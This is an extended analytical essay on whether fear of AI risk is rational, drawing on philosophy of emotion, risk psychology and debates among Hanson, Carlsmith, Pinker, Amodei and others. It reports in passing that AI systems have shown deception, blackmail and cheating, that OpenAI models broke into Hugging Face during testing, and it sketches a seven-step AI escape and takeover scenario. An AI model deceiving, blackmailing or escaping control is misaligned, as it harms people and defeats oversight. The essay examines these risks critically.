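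Scholars also worry about AI, and they can presumably distinguish films from forecasts. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what academic papers assume when they describe AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic publications, for work that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

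Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers present AI as humanity's rival and treat its scores in games and tests as steps towards general superiority. A considerable proportion link the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, and tend to assume this will happen but do not show how. Authors also commonly calculate probabilities for events that nobody has observed. One paper put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent, and another claimed systems based on language models could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers look more objective than they are and push readers towards action.

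Their most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. One exception is a paper by David Thorstad, who argues that AI's growth will run into physical limits and scarce resources. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers should prioritise.

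The criticism of machine consciousness is most damaging to the papers that rely on that idea, but it does not affect other arguments. Clark, for instance, said that his fears did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. A forecast that omits chips and electricity has a real gap, but pointing this out does not show that either will run short. Bareis and colleagues distrust other people's probabilities, yet calling a scenario implausible is also a judgment about how likely it is, and they offer no clear standard for making it.

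The researchers searched only these two databases, so they left out most books, preprints and forum posts, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. They may therefore have missed some of the best arguments for taking the risk seriously, and some of the best objections too, since they remark that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. They mostly report their findings in words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion", so readers cannot tell whether a weakness affects twenty papers or sixty.

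They also did not measure whether anyone was afraid. They inferred an emotional appeal from dramatic phrases such as "going rogue" and "gaining the upper hand", but a calm person can also write such phrases. Their account of the politics is also doubtful. They credit the investor Peter Thiel with helping to make existential risk central to American policy, whereas New Humanist describes him as one of the first people to warn against regulating AI out of fear.

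### Distrust of the unfamiliar

The economist Robin Hanson traced much of the fear to people's reaction to anything strange. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he described *othering*, in which people who share a fear unite against a group they see as dangerously different. He thought the alarm about AI was partly prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future systems will be like. In a post quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he compared fear of AI to fears about admitting too many foreigners or letting young people question tradition.

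If ignorance drives the fear, familiarity should reduce it. Yet worry in Britain rose in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and Hubinger, who studies AI systems for a living, is more alarmed than most people. Hanson could reply that nobody is familiar with the future systems that worry Hubinger.

On its own, Hanson's diagnosis would be a *motive argument*, which discounts a claim because of its holder's feelings or interests, and it would not show that AI is safe. But he also made an economic case. He expects many organisations to compete to sell AI systems, under laws that hold them liable for damage. When a system misbehaves, the company and its customers will usually bear most of the losses, so both have good reason to test for problems.

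Hanson applied the same reasoning to a violent takeover. Working adults could try to kill all retired people and take their property, but they don't. He thinks the main reason is the threat of punishment rather than kindness. Anyone who starts such a revolution must also fear becoming a victim of the next one, which the first would make easier. He expects AI systems to face similar incentives. His readers mainly feared that a single system would suddenly improve itself and take over. Unlike Agar and Vilaça, he estimated the chance of this, putting it at much less than 1 per cent because it requires several developments that have each been rare.

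Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replied that some differences deserve fear. If Bob likes to murder people, his neighbours are not bigots for wanting to keep him away from power. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky and others who share his fears do not mind that an AI would be made of silicon, and are generally happy to care about its welfare. His main objection was that Hanson too quickly infers that AI systems trained to fit into the human economy will have values like ours. Hanson also assumes that laws would still restrain them if they held most of the hard power. The comparison with retired people illustrates this problem, because workers expect to grow old and so have a personal reason to keep the old safe, whereas no AI system will become human.

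Carlsmith conceded Hanson's uncomfortable point that people who want to settle the values of future AI are trying to control beings who will come after them, and that most people would dislike it if their ancestors had done the same to them. A reader of Carlsmith's essay said that Carlsmith had overlooked Hanson's doubt that AI systems would act as one group. Clever people, similarly, could in principle unite against everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a group with shared interests.

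Hanson had also argued for patience. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, since people would know more about the problem later and the resources had other uses. That argument is weaker now because researchers can observe what AI agents do without close supervision, instead of having to imagine it.

### Whether talk of doom makes people give up

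Pinker's objection is more about what fear does to people than where it comes from. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and an essay he adapted from it, he argued that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. The United States expanded its nuclear arsenal in response to a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Saddam Hussein might have been developing.

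In both of Pinker's examples, people feared a human enemy and responded by arming or attacking. A campaign to pause AI instead asks people to hold back. His warning applies better to companies and governments that speed up because they fear a rival, the behaviour Coxon described.

He considered fatalism the greatest danger. "If humanity is screwed, why sacrifice anything to reduce potential risks?" he asked. As evidence, he cited a survey Randle and Eckersley carried out in early 2013. Among respondents who saw at least a 50 per cent chance that our way of life would end within a century, most agreed that because the future looks grim, people must focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

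The full results only partly support him. The majority was 52 per cent, compared with 42 per cent of the respondents who saw a smaller risk. But 79 per cent of the more pessimistic group also agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, as did 77 per cent of the others. Pinker summed up the fatalist's attitude as "Eat, drink and be merry". The closest statement in the survey was that people should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future, and 33 per cent of the pessimists agreed with it, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

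The survey supports his argument better among people who feared extinction. Of those who saw at least an even chance that humans would be wiped out, 60 per cent wanted to focus on themselves and their loved ones, compared with 44 per cent of the rest. They were also more likely to favour enjoying life now (38 per cent compared with 32), but about as likely as the others to want to transform society. The survey cannot show that pessimism caused any of these attitudes, since unhappy or distrustful people may be drawn to both the pessimism and the attitudes.

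More recent research also counts against simple fatalism. Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed about 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime are more afraid of global risks, including AI, and want to take costly action to stop them. Wanting to act doesn't mean they will, but these people had not concluded that action was pointless.

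Émile Torres, who has written several books on existential risk, raised a different objection in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*. Pinker had argued that estimates of catastrophe tend to be too high because people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it and pay more attention to bad news. Torres replied that other biases make estimates too low. One arises because only survivors can look back. They will find that humanity has not gone extinct, however likely extinction is, so its survival so far is weaker reassurance than it seems. Torres also cited Anders, who thought that faith in progress blinds people to the possibility of a bad end. Finding out which biases are stronger in a particular forecast requires examining it.

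Pinker also had specific reasons to dismiss the danger from AI, which he compared to the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. He thought people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate because humans happen to have both. He also found it absurd to think that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would put it in charge of everything without testing it. His advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* replied that people might create a dangerous system by accident. Testing looks less reassuring than Pinker assumed after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them.

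### How fear could harden into repressive law

Frightened people who do not give up may demand too much. The New Humanist article warned that fear "can harden law into tyranny" when democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that people often regret these measures once the fear fades. To guard against this, legislators should debate AI laws in public, limit their scope, and make them open to challenge and easy to reverse.

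The laws and institutions in the article look fairly mild by these standards. Britain and the United States created their institutes for testing advanced models without an act of Parliament or Congress, and critics said the institutes lacked transparency, but they could only make recommendations. The European Union's AI Act did better because elected representatives voted for it, it concentrates on high-risk uses, and it gives people a right to complain. Its main weakness is that it has periodic reviews but no firm expiry dates.

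Calm people also support some of the rules that alarmed people want. Bareis and colleagues criticise the California bill SB 1047 for its alarmist framing. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable for harm. Yet Hanson, who thinks most fears of AI are overblown, suggested in his Quillette essay that governments might extend liability to AI failures that hurt outsiders, and perhaps require companies to carry insurance.

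Other measures involve trade-offs. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on publishing AI models and training data make sense to someone who fears an uncontrollable system, but could make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies. The worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wants would go much further than these limits.

Some people may be open to such measures. According to Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, Billet's team found that people who expect human hubris to bring about the end of the world would accept extreme steps to prevent it. In Randle and Eckersley's survey, 58 per cent of those who saw at least an even chance of extinction agreed that "we are facing a final conflict between good and evil", twice the share among everyone else. Religious belief may explain much of that difference, but people who think they are in such a conflict are unlikely to insist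 on the other side's rights.

None of this makes delay safer. If AI causes a disaster, a government without rules will write them in the days afterwards, when the public is most frightened and least likely to object to emergency powers. Legislators who act earlier have time to hear objections and can include an expiry date, so a law passed out of fear lapses unless a later parliament sees a reason to renew it.

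## The view that fear should start an inquiry and evidence should settle it

Some people accept part of both cases, and think that fear is a good reason to investigate a possible danger but that the evidence should decide what a person believes. Someone who wakes to a noise downstairs is right to go and look, but she cannot tell from her pounding heart whether a burglar or the cat made it. Investigating the risks of AI takes far longer than checking a noise, so people also need to know how much to trust their fear in the meantime.

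### How fear makes people look for reasons

In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Michael Brady, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, tried to reconcile the common-sense ideas that people should sometimes pay attention to their emotions and that emotions often mislead them. He described an emotion as a process that takes time, starting with a snap judgement that something is dangerous, insulting or admirable. These judgements are crude because people evolved to make them quickly.

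Emotions are useful for learning because they "capture and consume" attention, a phrase of Brady's that John Monteleone quotes in his review of *Emotional Insight*. A frightened person keeps thinking about what frightened her, even when she would rather not, and begins to look for facts that would show whether her fear is justified. If she finds none that justify it, she has a reason to calm down.

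On this account, fear is not itself evidence of danger. Monteleone gives the example of a man whose terror of a lion leads him to notice its claws and teeth. These make the lion dangerous, and once he has taken them into account, his terror is no further evidence that it is. Brady thought that fear could temporarily stand in for reasons a person has not found yet, and someone who meets a lion should run before examining it. But the fear supports a belief in danger only if those reasons exist.

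The same point applies to AI researchers. Suppose one of them is afraid because nobody has a plan for controlling superintelligence. If someone has already taken the missing plan into account and becomes more worried when she learns of his fear, she is counting the missing plan twice. His fear should influence her only if it suggests that he knows something he hasn't told her.

Brady also distinguished knowing that something is dangerous from understanding why. He thought people want to understand, and that understanding helps them regulate their emotions. Someone who has only heard that AI is dangerous may be as nervous about a spell checker as about an agent that can break into a company's computers. If she understands that developers train systems on rough measures of what they want, she can ask which systems could do serious damage when the measure is wrong.

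### Whether people can perceive danger through fear

Christine Tappolet and Sabine Roeser, philosophers who write about emotion, think people can learn more from fear than this. They compare emotions to the senses. If a tomato looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red, unless the lighting is odd. In their view, feeling afraid of something can also be a reason to believe it is dangerous. Milona (2023), in a review of Brady's book, calls this view *perceptualism*. Harrison (2021) notes in *Affective justification*, a doctoral thesis on the subject, that it has won many supporters in recent years.

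Roeser has applied the idea to technology. She argues that calculations of expected deaths leave out morally important facts, such as whether people agreed to a risk and whether those who bear it will share the benefits, and that people often notice these facts through their emotions. Someone who is alarmed that a few companies are risking her life may therefore be right that they are wronging her. But she cannot tell from this injustice whether the chance of extinction is 10 per cent or 0.001 per cent, because nobody asked her permission in either case.

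Philosophers call fear *recalcitrant* when it persists after a person knows she is safe. Such fear is a useful test for both theories. A visitor to a tall tower may believe that its glass floor will hold her and still be unable to step onto it. Perceptualists can easily explain this, because illusions persist too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after someone measures them.

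But nobody thinks it irrational to keep seeing the illusion, whereas the visitor's fear seems slightly irrational, even to her. Tappolet replies that people can gradually retrain their fears but can't retrain their eyesight in the same way, so it makes sense to criticise only the fears. Brady's account suggests the more direct explanation that the visitor is still attending to a question she has already answered. His account is less clear about why she keeps searching, and he accepted that emotions sometimes outlast the discovery that they are unjustified.

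Both theories imply that the visitor should ignore her fear when deciding whether the floor is safe. They differ on fears that nobody has been able to check, such as the fear of superintelligence. How much weight such a fear deserves depends largely on how often people are afraid when nothing is wrong. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that something is dangerous, and she fears 90 per cent of dangerous things. If she also fears 60 per cent of safe things, her fear should raise her estimate only to about 14 per cent. If she fears just 5 per cent of safe things, it should raise her estimate to about 67 per cent.

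An experienced nurse who has a bad feeling about a patient may be closer to the second case, because she has seen what happened to many earlier patients. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence. Engineers who supervise AI agents every day may have learned when to be nervous about them, but they have not been able to test their instincts on far more capable systems.

### Fitting fear and useful fear

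People can also mean different things when they call a fear appropriate. In a 2000 paper, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished two meanings, which Vida Yao summarises as moral propriety and accuracy. An emotion is *fitting* if it presents its object accurately. Envy is fitting if a rival has something good that the envious person lacks, though it may still be wrong to envy him. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused by it. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term *moralistic fallacy* for the mistake of concluding that an emotion is inaccurate because it is wrong to feel it.

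Usefulness doesn't make an emotion fitting either. If someone offered you a thousand pounds to be afraid of a teacup, you would have a reason to want to be afraid, but the teacup would be no more dangerous.

Fear of AI is fitting if it is in proportion to a real danger. A danger can be real even if the harm never happens. Someone playing Russian roulette has good reason to be afraid, even if the chamber turns out to be empty. Similarly, if AI never causes a catastrophe, that alone will not prove that people were wrong to be afraid in 2026.

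On this view, it seems less relevant whether fear makes people miserable and fatalistic or motivates them to act, because either could be true whether or not AI is dangerous. Pinker's warning about fatalism is a reason to be careful about spreading fear, and Jonas's belief that people need strong feelings to act for future generations is a reason to encourage it, but neither helps anyone estimate what AI will do.

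A person can even have good reason to get rid of a fitting fear. *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* argues that, on a simple view of when anxiety is fitting, people ought to feel a lot of it, although prudence counts against this. Paytas (2021), in *Be not afraid*, goes further and defends fearlessness, arguing that fearless people have more harmonious minds and act on their values more reliably. Paytas adds that someone can want to avoid a threat without fearing it. A fearless safety researcher could therefore work as hard to prevent a catastrophe as a frightened one.

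Counting how many people share a fear also can't show whether it is fitting. D'Arms made this point about shame to Scarantino (2016), in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. He described a teenager who has become convinced that there is nothing wrong with being gay but still feels ashamed because his family and society condemn it. When the teenager concludes that his sexuality is not shameful, he is not reporting anyone's feelings, including his own. Likewise, polls on worry about AI can't show whether that worry is fitting.

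D'Arms also thinks that danger itself depends on fear, since people group certain things together as dangerous because humans are prone to fear them. In *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, Berker (2025) challenges the claim that any account of what makes fear fitting must refer to human responses. The dispute has limited bearing on AI risk, because human feelings may help determine which outcomes count as dangers but do not determine whether an AI system could kill everyone.

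In *Affective Engagement*, Pål Wallin argues that whether an emotion is fitting depends on the commitments of the person who feels it. If so, two people who agree about the probability of extinction could fittingly feel different amounts of fear because one cares more about future generations.

### "Feeling Rational" and the beliefs beneath a feeling

Yudkowsky defended strong feelings in about 2007, long before he called for a worldwide halt. In *Feeling Rational*, he rejected the idea that rational people must be unemotional. He judged an emotion by the beliefs it rests on, especially whether the person formed them reliably. If a hot iron is approaching your face and you think it is cool, your calm is as mistaken as fear of a cool iron would be. He therefore treated calm as an emotion that can be right or wrong, not the default.

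He also thought that feelings should follow beliefs. His example is a goblin in your closet that ties your shoelaces together. Whether you are furious or serene about the goblin should not change your guess about what you will find when you open the door. AI is slightly different because people's feelings affect what they do about it, which is the kind of feedback that interested Dupuy. A forecaster might reasonably lower her estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the public is frightened enough to demand safeguards, but her own fear is no reason to raise it.

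Robin Hanson replied that people are right to expect more bias where emotions are stronger, and that they need better ways to tell which emotions are biased. Another reader wrote that while learning to ski, he felt afraid whenever he could not see the trail ahead, even though he considered his fear of heights irrational. Correcting his beliefs would not have helped, because his fear already conflicted with them.

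Yudkowsky's test also does not specify how strong a feeling should be. Two people may have equally good grounds for thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, yet one lies awake every night while the other hardly thinks about it. A later reply, *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, argues that emotions can be rational only in the sense of being useful, since no theorem of probability requires anyone to feel sad at bad news. In its example, someone is sad because she thinks AI will probably cause a disaster. Her sadness may make her worse at preventing the disaster and tempt her to talk herself into a lower estimate. A commenter added that if she does, she may end up working on the wrong things.

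### Amodei's criticism of doomerism

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asked for a sober, factual discussion of AI risk. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and calling for extreme measures without enough evidence. He called this *doomerism*, meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about the risk. He expected it to cause a backlash, and by 2026 he thought politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities, even though the real danger was closer. He also thought it would be absurd to say there was nothing to worry about.

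Some people think an AI system will no more turn on humanity than a robot vacuum cleaner will, because developers train it to do what people ask. Amodei replied that AI systems have already shown behaviour such as deception, blackmail and cheating. Others think training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, because power helps with almost any task. He objected that this treats a vague argument as a proof. In practice, he wrote, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing a single goal. His own claim was more modest: AI systems develop many strange behaviours, and some of these could become persistent and destructive as the systems improve.

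Amodei comes close to following the middle position, because he tests both extremes against what AI systems have actually done. The word "doomerism" adds much less to his case, since he still needs the argument about training to show that the pessimists are wrong. He also appeals to the imagination, hoping to "jolt people awake". He begins the essay with a scene from the science-fiction film *Contact* and asks readers to picture 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

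Amodei's policy is more open to challenge. He wanted limited rules at first, and stronger ones if clearer evidence of imminent danger appeared. Jonas would have asked whether that evidence would arrive while people could still act on it. Amodei also runs a company that is building more powerful systems in the meantime. His interest does not make him wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to decide how much evidence is enough.

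### Valentine's advice to people who are terrified of AI

Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. He has described using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In late 2022, he posted "Here's the exit" on LessWrong, a web forum where many members discuss AI risk. He wrote it for people with the same problem, and argued that they were covering up a pain that had nothing to do with AI. In his view, thinking about doom distracted them from the pain without removing its cause, so they kept needing more distraction.

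His test was that if your body is preparing for an emergency, but your survival does not depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not seeing your situation accurately. He advised people to pause when thoughts of AI came up and gently notice what they felt in their bodies. He said that he was not denying AI risk, and that the arguments for it might well be correct.

Some readers recognised themselves. One said that brooding about AI strategy had been a form of escapism, and that stopping had been an important step towards real progress on the problem. Others reported no such experience but still believed that AI was likely to wipe out humanity. One of them, worried about not being frightened enough, had tried to visualise the catastrophe and felt a calm sadness instead of panic. Because readers chose whether to reply, these reports do not show how common either experience is,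 but they are enough to refute the claim that everyone who worries about AI has this habit.

Another reader challenged the test with a thought experiment. A woman locked in a room will die of thirst in a few days unless she opens the door, which has a five-digit combination lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take nearly 28 hours. No single minute matters much, but the danger is real and she should start soon. A defender of Valentine answered that a racing heart would not help her with the lock, and that she would do better to work through the combinations steadily. That is a reasonable point about which state of mind is useful, but it does not support the implication in Valentine's wording that her fear is a hallucination.

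Critics also complained that his diagnosis could apply to anything people care about, even a baseball team. He made it harder to challenge by suggesting that anyone who felt the need to ask about the real AI problem was speaking from the addiction. The diagnosis may still help someone who applies it to herself, and she can do so without changing her mind about AI, since a person whose dread began in childhood may have fixed on a real danger. One reader proposed a fairer test than introspection. Two groups would work on the same research problem, one in a mood of doom and the other sober, to see which made more progress.

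### Whether a frightened search can be fair

The main objection to the middle position is that the emotion that starts a search may also bias what people find. Monteleone's example is a dangerous driver who gets angry when somebody honks at him. His anger helps him shift the blame for an accident he nearly caused, rather than leading him to investigate what happened. Brady knew that people sometimes invent reasons for their emotions, but he thought they did so after honestly looking for real ones. Monteleone replies that some may never have wanted the truth, and may only have been protecting their pride or status.

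Fear could also distort an inquiry into AI in a less obvious way. A frightened reader may accept an alarming study at once but look for flaws in a reassuring one. She could then reach a biased conclusion even though she consulted evidence throughout. Experiments on how fear affects estimates of risk can show how large such effects tend to be.

Brady answered that understanding keeps emotions in check. A person who understands what makes things dangerous knows when she can trust her fear and when she needs to think again. Monteleone considers this a concession, because it means fear leads to understanding only with help from something else, such as a desire for the truth. Brady's answer also offers little to people who do not yet understand the danger they are facing. That includes everyone in the case of superintelligence, where the stakes are highest.

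The middle position can withstand this objection because it does not depend on fear being self-correcting. Monteleone accepts that emotions can help people who have the right motives and skills. Other people can supply some of what a frightened person lacks. Someone who does not share her fear can check her reasoning, or she and a sceptic can agree beforehand on what would change their minds, as Richards and colleagues tried to do with their checkpoints.

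Leaving the inquiry to calm people would not remove bias. An official who feels no concern about AI may never investigate its risks, and an investor who hopes to profit from it may stop at the first reassuring answer.

Fear also influences which questions people ask, which is a harder problem. Suppose frightened researchers test AI systems only for deception, sabotage and attempts to escape, and report every success and failure honestly. Each result could be correct, but a newspaper reader who hears only about the failures will think the systems are much more dangerous than the researchers do. The researchers can partly correct this by publishing how many tests they ran and how many found nothing wrong.

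## What fear and vivid imagining do to judgements of probability

Frightened people tend to give higher estimates of risk than calm people, but the average difference in experiments is small. Imagining an event in detail can also raise people's estimates of its probability, among professionals as well as students. Psychologists have found other errors that make dangers look smaller, so knowing that people misjudge risks does not show who is misjudging the risk from AI.

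### Fear and estimates of risk

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) argued that how a bad mood affects people's expectations depends on the emotion, whereas psychologists had previously thought that any bad mood would make people expect worse outcomes. Frightened people tend to see events as uncertain and beyond their control, while angry people feel more certain and in control. Lerner and Keltner therefore expected fear to make people pessimistic about risks and anger to make them optimistic.

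They ran four studies. In the first, 75 students filled in questionnaires about how fearful and angry they usually were, then chose between two programmes for fighting a disease, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. Fearful students tended to prefer the certain result. In the second, 601 students compared their own chances of various events, such as a heart attack before the age of 50, with other people's. Fearful students were more pessimistic, while angry students' answers were closer to those of happy students. The third, with 118 students, found that the contrast between fear and anger was much weaker for events that people clearly could or clearly could not predict and control. In the fourth, they induced fear or anger and saw the same pattern, which suggests that the emotions caused it.

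Some of these results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first three studies in an online survey of 780 American adults. More fearful people were again more pessimistic. The correlation between general fearfulness and optimism about 23 life events was −0.39, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. But fearful people were no more likely to avoid the gamble. When asked about bad events, such as cancer or a car accident, angry people were pessimistic too.

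The title of Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, fairly describes the evidence for Lerner and Keltner's theory. The replication by Lu and colleagues supports the link between fear and pessimism. It cannot show that fear causes pessimism, because they left out the fourth study, and expecting bad things to happen to them may make people fearful.

The broadest evidence comes from *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020), which combined 136 results from 50 articles, covering 9,544 people. Some researchers frightened people with film clips, pictures, music or their own memories, while others measured how anxious people already were. On average, fear had a correlation of 0.22 with more caution or higher estimates of risk. If fear and caution both follow a bell curve, someone who is more fearful than most people has about a 57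 per cent chance of also being more cautious than most, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relationship.

The individual results varied widely, from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies frightened people took significantly more risks. Wake and colleagues also checked whether stronger fear had a larger effect. Across 53 results, the studies with the largest differences in reported fear between groups did not have the largest differences in caution.

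*The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, another review of experiments, also describes the findings on fear and anger as mixed in both direction and size. In *Effects of multiple discrete emotions on risk-taking propensity*, Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) put 307 students into a neutral state or one of five emotional states. The neutral students took the fewest risks. If fear simply made people cautious, the frightened students would have taken fewer risks than the neutral ones.

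Reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001 are closer to the case of AI, because the danger was real and many people feared it. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports a study of a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. Fear increased their estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, while anger reduced both. On average, participants put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 21 per cent. If they had been right, almost 60 million Americans would have been hurt. The angry people were closer to the truth because anger lowered estimates that were too high, not because they knew more about terrorism.

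### What people would pay to avoid an electric shock

Fear can also affect how people react to a probability they already know. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students to imagine that they might receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Some students read that the chance was 1 per cent and others that it was 99 per cent. They then said how much they would pay to avoid it. Other students answered the same question about losing $20. The typical (median) answers were:

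| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |

The shock became 99 times more likely, but the price rose by less than half. Cass Sunstein named this pattern probability neglect. The experimenters had told the students the probability, so the students had not misjudged it. Probability neglect could therefore explain why a reader would be about as alarmed by a 1 per cent risk from AI as by a risk of more than 10 per cent, but not why Hubinger's estimate is the higher number.

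The students in this experiment may have overreacted to the small risk or underreacted to the large one. Critics of fear usually cite the experiment as evidence of overreaction. If avoiding a near-certain shock was worth $10, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one was worth only about 10 cents, and the students offered $7, 70 times as much. But if $7 was a reasonable price for avoiding the small chance, $10 was far too little for avoiding the large one. Similarly, someone terrified by a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI may be willing to do little more if it rises to 50 per cent.

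Fear may not be the cause of this neglect of probability either. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010) argued that people respond less to probability when an outcome is not an amount of money. It is easy to work out 1 per cent of $20, but hard to say what 1 per cent of a shock or a coffee mug is worth. Human extinction has no obvious price, so people might neglect its probability even if they felt nothing.

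An experiment supporting the wider theory has also failed to replicate. In Rottenstreich and Hsee's original version, 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most took the money when both were certain, but most preferred the kiss when each had only a 1 per cent chance. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated the experiment in 2018 with more than 7,000 people and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. The project did not repeat the shock experiment, so probability neglect may still be real. But a survey about imaginary shocks is weak evidence for broad claims about frightened voters.

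### Imagining an outcome

Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Carroll (1978) found that people then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely, even though they had learned nothing new about either candidate. He explained this by the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

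Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) showed that imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. They told students at Arizona State University about an invented disease, Hyposcenia-B, supposedly spreading on campus. One version had familiar symptoms, such as headaches, aching muscles and low energy. The other had symptoms that are hard to picture, including a vague sense of disorientation and an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read the same description, those who imagined catching the familiar version thought they were more likely to get the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard-to-picture version thought they were less likely to get it.

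Most people can easily imagine a robot army because they have seen one in a film. They have probably never seen anything like companies and governments gradually handing their decisions to systems that nobody understands. Someone who tries to picture this and fails may conclude that it won't happen. Two people who think hard about AI could therefore end up disagreeing more, even if neither has learned anything new.

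This is a problem for people who follow Jonas's method and then estimate how likely the imagined disaster is. Imagining the disaster may have changed their estimate, and they cannot easily tell by how much or in which direction.

### Detailed stories and separate routes

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14 per cent for the first group and 0.47 per cent for the second.

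The two groups' answers cannot both be right, because relations could also break down without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. An invasion of Poland gives the superpowers a reason to break off relations, so adding it makes the story more convincing but less probable. Scenarios about AI, such as *AI 2027*, can have the same effect, since a scenario has to explain how each event leads to the next.

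Suppose that a story about AI has seven steps:

1. A company builds an AI system that can do most AI research.
2. The company uses it to design a successor.
3. The successor is far more capable than any human.
4. It has aims that its makers did not intend.
5. Their tests fail to reveal this.
6. It gains control of enough computers and machines to survive on its own.
7. Nobody stops it before it kills everyone.

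If each of the seven steps is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of seven, or about 21 per cent. The story is already less likely than not by the fourth step, at 41 per cent. A reader who agrees that each step is likely can easily conclude that the ending is likely too. Small disagreements about each step also make a large difference to the result, which is 48 per cent if each step is 90 per cent likely and 8 per cent if each is 70 per cent likely.

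Multiplying probabilities can also mislead people in the other direction. In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplied to about 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted that he had been guessing like a pundit. One problem is that a candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the later ones should rise. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone who splits a danger into enough steps, and cautiously gives each a middling probability, can make almost any danger look very unlikely.

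The 21 per cent is also the probability of only one story, and a catastrophe could happen in other ways. Suppose there are five independent routes to disaster, such as an AI system escaping control or a terrorist using one to design a deadly virus, and each has a 5 per cent chance. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent, which leaves a 23 per cent chance of disaster. Someone who examines only one route and dismisses it as a 5 per cent risk will miss most of the danger.

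This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the five routes are independent. If they all require AI to become much more capable, they are likely to become possible together or not at all. The total risk is 5 per cent if either all five disasters happen or none does, and 25 per cent if no two can happen together. A list of five dangers is therefore not enough to show how large the total risk is.

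Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) proposed *support theory* to explain why lists have such a strong effect. In their view, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The probability people give to description A over its alternative B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)), where *s* is the support they find for each description. Describing A in more detail tends to increase its support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked. Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58 per cent on average. When others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73 per cent.

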